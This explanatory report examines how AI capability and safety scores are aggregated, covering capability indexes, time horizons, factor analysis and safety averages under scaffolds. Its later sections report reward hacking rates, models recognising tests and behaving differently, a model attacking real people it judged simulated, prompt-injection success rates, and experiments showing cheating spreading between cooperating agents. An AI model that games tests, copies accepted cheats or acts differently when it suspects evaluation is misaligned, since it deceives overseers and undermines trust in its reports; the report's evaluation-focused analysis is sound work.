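P has a higher average than Q only because it was tested on easier benchmarks. The fitted abilities rank Q above P, which matches their order on the one benchmark both models were tested on. The fitted abilities also predict the missing scores, such as 12% for P on the hard benchmark.

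No single ability value matches all of R's scores, which imply an ability of about 3 on the easy benchmark, 2 on the medium one and 4 on the hard one. With the benchmark difficulties held fixed, an ability of 3 gives the smallest sum of squared errors. Q and R therefore get the same index value, although R solves 50% of the hard tasks and Q solves only 27%.

Ho and colleagues estimated the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The predicted scores would not change if the same amount were added to every ability and difficulty, or if all the abilities and difficulties were doubled and the slopes halved. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60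 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. Epoch AI, a research group, uses the same method with different units for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The formula explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of its errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies have concentrated on different abilities.

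### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarizes ability as a length of time. It gives models tasks that people have also done, and records how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is that horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

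This is the same S-shaped curve as before, except that a task's difficulty is now the logarithm of the time people need to complete it, instead of a number fitted to the models' scores. The exponent s measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, which matters to anyone who needs reliable work. For example, two models can both have a 50% horizon of four hours but differ in s. The model with s = 1 succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, while the model with s = 0.5 reaches 80% only on 15-minute tasks.

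METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* dates the first version of the time-horizon measure to March 2025. Models soon became too capable for its tasks to measure well. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer. But Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show where its limit was. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also became more sensitive to how analysts fitted the curve. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had affected earlier models less.

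The current version, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

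The update also includes open-ended tasks, on which models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Task length alone would not have predicted these results, because two tasks that take a person equally long can require very different amounts of judgment.

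### Why one number works as well as it does

A single index can be useful because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Factor analysis measures how strong this pattern is by treating each benchmark score as a combination of a few unseen quantities, called factors, and a remainder specific to that benchmark. With one factor, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains.

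*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark's loading on this factor was above 0.76, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variance in each. In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Yiven Zhu (2026) found that the first factor explained 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. Zhu also cites a figure of 72% from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025).

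The agreement among these three figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because the first is a share of all the variance, while the other two exclude variance specific to each benchmark. Haznitrama et al. and Zhu also both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent.

Better evidence for an index is that it can predict something outside itself. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with METR results to relate fitted ability to the time horizon, and tested the relationship on the others. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for comparison, the median was 62%. Their formula gives the horizon in minutes as

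time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-4 this is about 4 minutes, and for GPT-5 about three hours.

A strong common factor in benchmark scores can reflect model size rather than a single underlying skill. Kearns found that this appeared to be true of the dominant factor in an older collection of benchmark results. If larger models are better at both arithmetic and translation, scores on the two will rise together even if the skills have little else in common.

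How well an index predicts a particular skill also depends on the range of models in the sample. Suppose a model's coding score is the sum of its general ability and a separate coding skill, and the two vary independently. Among models released over several years, general ability has a standard deviation of 3 and coding skill has a standard deviation of 1, so general ability explains 9/10 of the variance in coding scores. Among models released in the same month, general ability may have a standard deviation of only 1, the same as coding skill, so it explains only half. An index of general ability could then separate old models from new ones very well but predict poorly which of this month's models writes the best code.

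### One factor, but better forecasts from several

Zhu tested whether benchmarks meant to resemble paid work measure anything beyond general ability, using data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. After setting a minimum number of scores, Zhu kept 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model with one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", covering professional tasks, work at a computer terminal, banking and the use of software tools.

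Before collecting the data, Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, with numerical thresholds. According to file records, the plan predates the data by about an hour, but Zhu deposited it publicly only after the data were collected.

| Prediction | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor has over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| Release date explains at least 30% of the variation in that factor | 50.5% | Yes |
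| Adjusting for release date lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7) | No |
| After that adjustment, the economic benchmarks form their own factor | Only one factor retained | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than a single index | Mean squared error lower by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) | Yes, with linear methods |

Zhu compared the real scores with random numbers in a table of the same size to decide how many factors to keep. Each possible factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variance in scores it explains. With twelve standardized benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. The first was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data rarely exceed. The second was 0.91, below the corresponding threshold of 1.57, so only one factor met the criterion for keeping.

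In the prediction test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their plain average or three factors. Zhu fitted each prediction rule on four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced squared error by 0.037, or about a sixth. Three factors also predicted better than the average on seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks.

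The result depended on the prediction method. Ridge regression and elastic net, which use weighted sums of their inputs, predicted all four economic benchmarks better with the three factors than with the single average. Random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, predicted all four better with the single average, and by wider margins of 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods fitted the economic scores worse with either set of inputs, and 96 models may be too few for them to use the extra factors well, which is a reason to give the linear results more weight. But Zhu's plan had not specified a method, so the three factors' advantage is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

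#### How both results can be true

A second ability can be too small to pass the retention rule and still improve a forecast. Suppose each economic score is

0.9 × general ability + 0.3 × skill at long tasks + remainder

where the two abilities are independent with a variance of 1, and the remainder has a variance of 0.10. The other eight benchmarks depend only on general ability, with the same weight of 0.9. The second eigenvalue is then about 0.4, well short of 1.57. A forecaster who knows only general ability has a mean squared error of 0.19 on an economic score, while one who knows both abilities has an error of 0.10.

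The retention rule tests whether a second dimension stands out against chance patterns in a small table, whereas the prediction test is for detecting any reliable reduction in error. In this report's terms, the average was not sufficient for prediction when Zhu used linear methods, although it came fairly close.

The choice of single number also mattered. The plain average explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, while the first of Zhu's three factors, used alone, explained only 11%. Therefore, even when one factor dominates, some ways of estimating a single factor may give a poor index.

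#### Release dates and the 96 models

Newer models tend to score higher on everything, which by itself produces correlations between benchmarks. When Zhu removed the part of each score predicted by release date, the first factor's share of the variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for this fall includes zero, so its size is uncertain. When the analysis included only one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points.

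The adjustment removes real progress as well as any effect of release date, so it does not show that general ability is an illusion. The adjustment matters most for choosing between models released at about the same time. Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window for that purpose.

Only 96 of the 421 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and every result in the table comes from those 96. They are mostly leading models that had been run on the newer economic tests. Some were near-duplicates, though the prediction result was almost the same with 89 distinct models. Zhu also hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three could help predict it. Hiding all four at once would be a stricter test of whether older benchmarks can predict performance on work-like tasks. Leaderboard data can't show whether any of the twelve predict performance in an actual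 job.

### What an index leaves out for a particular job

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for AI agents on real research inside the company. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, supplies two of the rates below.

| Tasks | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, October | 46% (23% in March) |
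| Four to eight hours of human work, October | 35% (13% in March) |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The 46% covers tasks of one estimated length in one month. The last five rows come from a separate analysis that groups tasks by kind, so they are not a breakdown of that figure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October rates for broader categories, such as 69% for communication and 43% for research infrastructure. Readers therefore can't recover the 46% by averaging the other rows, or conclude that agents complete 79% of monitoring tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

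The differences between kinds of work still matter for planning. If four fifths of a team's tasks are monitoring and the rest are writing serving code, the rates in the table imply an overall success rate of 68%. If the proportions are reversed, the overall rate is 36%. A team could therefore go from 36% to 68% by changing what it delegates, without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the rise since March.

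Time horizons can similarly mislead when people apply them to other work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons projected from capability indexes with records of work inside two companies. At 80% success, the internal horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The projected horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

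Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work, since benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. These comparisons are good evidence that a one-week horizon does not mean an AI can do any given week of someone's job, though they do not invalidate METR's measurements.

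A model can do well on several hard tests without scoring high on an index. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model came fourth of five on the Artificial Analysis index in OpenAI's own comparison. Someone choosing a model for mathematics or security testing would learn more from the separate scores.

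The models that lead an index may still fall short of what an employer requires. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six, including the two that lead Epoch's index, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The index ranks models against one another, which is not enough to tell whether either of the two leaders could replace an employee.

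### Scales without natural units

Benchmark points, unlike kilometers, have no fixed size, because the designer decides which tasks to include. If 30 of a test's 100 problems depend on one technique, a model that learns it may gain 30 points. If only three problems depend on it, the same improvement would add 3 points. A large jump can therefore result as easily from many problems that need the same technique as from unusually fast progress, and a score of 50% does not mean that a model is halfway to mastering the subject.

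Combining many benchmarks may even out some of these distortions, but not those that most benchmarks share, such as a bias toward tasks that are easy to mark. The fitted scale also depends on the choice of curve. Replacing the ability values with others in the same order, and changing the formula to match, would give the same predicted scores but change the gaps between models.

Ho and colleagues' formula for the time horizon provides an example:

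| Model | Fitted ability | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

On the ability scale, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is only slightly larger than the step before it, but in minutes it is about eight times as large. Both columns rank the models in the same order, and each can be calculated from the other. They differ only on how much faster progress became.

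The choice of scale affects claims that AI development is accelerating. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and, using the company's capability index, estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That interval does not account for the choice of scale. If the index had stretched the upper part of its range more, the same models would have shown a larger speed-up. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it might exaggerate the real improvement.

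A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index value because hours have a meaning outside the test. But it is still unclear whether going from one hour to two is as much progress as going from one week to two. Comparing when developers reach the same index value avoids this problem. If one developer reaches it in March and another in September, the second is six months behind at that level, and changing the scale would not affect that gap as long as the models stayed in the same order.

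## Average safety scores for AI models and groups of agents

Companies and regulators that want one number for a model's safety usually use a rate, such as the share of test prompts the model answers safely or the share of tasks on which it cheats. Like a capability index, a safety rate depends on the testers' choices, including the prompts and their languages, the kinds of harm covered, the format of the answers, and the instructions and software around the model. Some published rates also average over several models.

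As with the success rates of OpenAI's research agents, the overall rate depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts in English and 15% of prompts in other languages. A test with 95% English prompts gives an overall rate of 1.7%. If 40% of users' prompts are in English, users get unsafe answers to 9.4% of their prompts.

### Four kinds of safety in one average

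Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much several of these choices matter. The study put up to 2,617 test items to each of six leading models in their February 2026 versions. Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to complete one task:

- ReAct has the model reason in steps, with simple tools such as a calculator.
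- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- Map-reduce has the model split a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

This produced 62,808 responses. Gringras removed those that were empty, could not be scored, or came from the wrong model or prompt, and analysed the remaining 60,112. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, and later added the sycophancy benchmark in an addendum. Sycophancy here means choosing the answer that agrees with the user's stated views.

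| Benchmark | Safe response | Safe when answering directly | Change under map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Does not rely on a stereotype | 90.8% | about −8.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Picks the truth over a common misconception | 83.5% | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones | 74.5% | +8.4 |
| Sycophancy | Resists agreeing with the user | 33.8% | +0.4 |
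| All four | | 75.9% | −7.3 |

Benchmarks with more items count more toward the overall figure. If the four benchmarks counted equally, the fall would be just under 5 points instead of 7.3.

An overall score can also hide a model's weakest category. Llama 4 Maverick gave safe answers to 67.0% of all items but only 11.0% of the sycophancy items. A company building a service that advises people on their opinions would learn little from the overall score.

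Even a single category's score can combine opposite failures: refusing harmless prompts and answering dangerous ones. XSTest and OR-Bench together have 375 harmless prompts and 125 dangerous ones, so a model that answered every request would score 75%, slightly above the six models' average. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which raised its score, while Llama 4's refusals of dangerous prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. The category's average rose, but someone worried about dangerous answers would care more about Llama 4's change.

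### Changes that cancel

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score. The table shows the share of non-sycophantic answers for the five models with valid data.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
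| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

On average, a model's score moved about 9 points up or down. These gains and losses nearly cancel, but that depends on which models Gringras included. Without Opus, the average change would be a gain of 4.8 points, and without Llama 4 it would be a loss of 4.1. The changes also matter for choosing a model because they alter the ranking. Opus is the least sycophantic of the five when it answers directly, but it comes third under map-reduce, well behind GPT-5.2.

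Changes in individual answers also mostly cancelled out. Gringras compared 2,473 pairs of answers, each pair from the same model to the same item with and without map-reduce. The answer changed from sycophantic to independent in 336 pairs and from independent to sycophantic in 330. More than a quarter of the answers changed, but the number of independent answers rose by only six.

One possible cause is that the models' sub-questions sometimes repeated details from the sycophancy items about the user's politics, values or opinions. When they did, 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus repeated such details on about half of the items and Llama 4 on about a quarter, which fits the direction of their changes. But Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the association doesn't show that the repeated details caused the sycophancy.

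Gringras also found that scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The 0.5% measures how far each scaffold shifts the average over all models and benchmarks, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A scaffold can still have a large effect on a particular model. The 16.8-point fall is the relevant figure for a company that has already chosen Opus and is deciding whether to use map-reduce.

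#### A changed model or a changed test?

Some of the 7.3-point fall in overall safety comes from how map-reduce handles test questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the step that splits a question usually drops the answer options. The calls that do most of the processing then answer an open-ended question, and only the final call includes the options again.

Gringras restored the answer options on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. The fix also changed the wording of the prompts, so these percentages only roughly measure how much the missing options mattered. Real requests rarely come with answer options, so a company that uses map-reduce on them might not see the same drop in scores.

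In a separate experiment, five models answered matched items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, the average score was 33.7% in the multiple-choice version and 53.3% in the open-ended version. GPT-5.2 ranked first in the multiple-choice version (57.1% to Opus's 42.1%), but Opus led in the open-ended version (75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%). A program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each gap between formats may come from the scoring. Either way, safety scores are hard to compare without knowing their answer formats.

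### Can one index rank models by safety?

A composite safety index ranks models reliably if much the same models come out ahead whichever safety benchmarks go into it. Statisticians measure this with a generalizability coefficient, G, which runs from 0 to 1. In its simplest form,

G = C / (C + S / n)

C is the variance among models in what is common to all the benchmarks, S is the variance from strengths and weaknesses specific to one benchmark, and n is the number of benchmarks. If one model scores 90% and 50% on two benchmarks and another scores 50% and 90%, their averages are equal, and C and G are both zero. If one scores 90% and 80% and the other scores 60% and 50%, the first leads by 30 points on both benchmarks, so S is zero and G is 1.

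Gringras's earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, estimated G at 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752. An estimate of zero means that the models' overall scores differed no more than expected if their strengths were all specific to individual benchmarks. Gringras concluded that no composite index of these data was reliable. The interval does not support so firm a conclusion, because it includes values at which an index would be fairly useful.

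The interval was wide despite the tens of thousands of responses because they came from only six models and four benchmarks. Collecting more responses would measure each model's score on each benchmark more precisely, but would not show how the models would rank on a fifth kind of safety. Similarly, a survey of 10,000 patients at four hospitals may describe those hospitals very well but still be a poor guide to hospitals in general.

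The paper's October 2026 revision changed the estimate of G from zero to 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. One correction removed 2,000 sycophancy responses that came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Those responses had given Gemini a sycophancy score of 6%, the lowest of the six models, although it scored 89.6% on the other three benchmarks combined. A gap that large makes models look inconsistent, so it may partly explain the original estimate of zero.

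The remaining uncertainty about G greatly affects how many benchmarks an index would need under the simple formula. If G is 0.251 with four benchmarks, the index would need about 48 similar benchmarks to reach 0.8. If G is 0.879, four are more than enough, and if it is zero, no number would be enough. Gringras currently concludes that the interval is too wide to justify deciding whether to deploy a model based on one composite score. That conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that such a score measures nothing.

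#### Why people still need averages

A company that has to pick one model must rank the candidates in some way. If one model is less biased and another less sycophantic, the company must decide how much weight to give each fault, and applying those weights produces an index. An explicit index at least lets others see and change the weights.

The weights matter less when differences are large or point the same way. If a model is safer than its rival in every category, any sensible index will rank it higher. Averages were also enough to answer some of Gringras's questions. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the overall safety rate by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin the study had set in advance for treating a scaffold as equivalent to direct use. Someone estimating the effect across a similar mix of models and tasks could reasonably ignore both scaffolds, although the expected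 fall for GPT-5.2 with the multi-agent scaffold is 3.9 points.

### What a cheating rate predicts elsewhere

Much larger differences appear in a December 2026 comparison by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Its tracker measures reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

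| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

It is easier to tell how widespread a model's cheating is when its average rate is high. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a rate of 50.9% would require some cheating in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios, and 62.8% would require it in at least 16. But any rate up to 4% could come from a single scenario. A rate of 0.8%, for example, could come from cheating in one in five runs of one scenario, or in one in 125 runs of every scenario.

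The consequences depend on how the cheating is distributed. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent has a 0.8% probability of cheating at each chance, independently of the others, it has a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances. If all the cheating happens in one kind of task, an agent that never gets that task will never cheat, while one that does only that task will cheat in 20% of its runs. Results for each scenario would show which case applies.

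Gray Swan also argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher. That could be true if models learn a general habit of cheating in training, but a cheating rate from 25 scenarios does not test the claim. Testing it would require checking whether the models that cheat more on low-stakes tasks also cheat more on high-stakes ones.

The tracker's other measures give some reason for caution about using one rate to measure general safety. The tracker covers 17 criteria, including attacks that hide instructions in a prompt to change a model's behaviour. According to Fakti.bg, such attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. TechRadar lists Moonshot and Nvidia among the companies with double-figure cheating rates, so the two weaknesses may sometimes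 occur together, but these examples are too few to measure how closely they are related.

Cheating rates from other tests are not directly comparable either. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the runs may miss some cheating. A different definition or a better monitor would change the rate even if the models behaved the same way.

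#### When a model suspects a test

A model's average test score may not predict its behavior in real use if it acts differently when it suspects a test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has found cases where its models recognized a test and acted differently. The company also thinks its models may recognize tests more often than researchers believe, so evaluators cannot rely on excluding the runs where they detect recognition and averaging the rest. Monitoring models in real use could reveal such differences, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

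A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always make it look safer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI test in which the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In recreations of the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A test average could therefore be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from the average alone.

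### When one agent's cheating leads to another's

All the rates so far treat each run as separate, but AI agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's output becomes part of the next one's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how this affects cheating. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

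Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code. One test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that produced that test's wrong answer. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and AI readers who did not know the experimental condition then checked them.

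When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code that passed the tests as accepted, even if it passed by cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to a statement in the team instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same statement, 30 of 68 cheated. One sentence in the instructions could therefore change the solo rate, even before any agent had seen another's work.

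In later rounds, 94% of agents with an accepted cheat in their record cheated, compared with 4% of those with only honest work in it. Some problems may simply have been easier to cheat on, which would raise cheating by an agent and its teammates alike. To rule this out, Vaid planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
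|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

GPT-4.1 cheats least when there is no cheat to copy, but after one accepted cheat it cheats more than GPT-5.6 Terra. Someone who chose between the two by the first column would pick GPT-4.1, even though it cheats more in a team where a cheat has been accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted. If its probability of cheating had been 4.1% each time, as in Gray Swan's scenarios, it would have had only about a 3% chance of never cheating in 84 independent cases. The same model can therefore have different cheating rates in two tests of reward hacking.

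#### Five agents in a line

The average rate at which agents cheat alone cannot predict how often they cheat as a group, as a hypothetical network shows. Five agents are arranged in a line, and each sees only its immediate neighbours' work. One is a starter, which always cheats, three are copiers, which cheat only after a neighbour has cheated, and one is a refuser, which never cheats. When each agent works alone, only the starter cheats, so the average solo rate is 20%.

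| Order along the line | Solo rate | Final group rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starter, copier, copier, copier, refuser | 20% | 80% |
| Copier, starter, refuser, copier, copier | 20% | 40% |
| Starter, refuser, copier, copier, copier | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, the cheat passes along the line until it reaches the refuser. In the last row, the refuser sits beside the starter and stops the cheat from reaching the other agents. All three rows have the same agents and the same number of links. Even a full list of solo results would not be enough to predict the outcome, because copiers and refusers look identical when they work alone. A forecaster needs to know how each agent responds to a cheat and whose work that agent sees.

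#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Over five rounds, each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Unlike the team records, these networks did not label any submission as accepted. In some networks, the planted honest agents also posted warnings that the test was faulty.

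Where those agents stayed silent, the cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may come from differences between problems, since cheating neighbours would be more common on problems where cheating was easy. The experiments with planted records are therefore better evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

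If the gap does come from copying, a rough calculation shows how much the number of neighbours matters. Let x be the current cheating rate and m the number of neighbours whose work each agent sees. Treating neighbours as independent, the chance that at least one of them cheated is 1 − (1 − x)^m, so

next cheating rate = 0.02 + 0.42 × [1 − (1 − x)^m]

Starting from no cheating, the rate settles at these values:

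| Neighbours seen by each agent | Long-run cheating rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 6 | 42% |

All five rows describe agents that cheat 2% of the time without a cheating neighbour. With six neighbours, the rate in successive rounds is 2%, 7%, 16%, 30% and 39%, so a test that stopped after one round would miss nearly all of the eventual cheating. In a real network, cheating tends to cluster, which would lower these figures because fewer agents would have a cheating neighbour. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34% of agents when links were random and 26% when linked agents tended to have neighbours in common, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

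#### Stopping the spread

Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Cheats spread more when they were labelled as accepted, so agents probably took the label as permission. But even a rejected cheat gave agents working code that passed the faulty test. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

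Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. In teams without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when the record contained one cheater and the chat had no warning. One warning in the chat cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. Despite a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. A note placed in the record instead of the chat made almost no difference. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

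Cheating also carried over to a new task in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results do not show how often cheating starts to spread in ordinary use.
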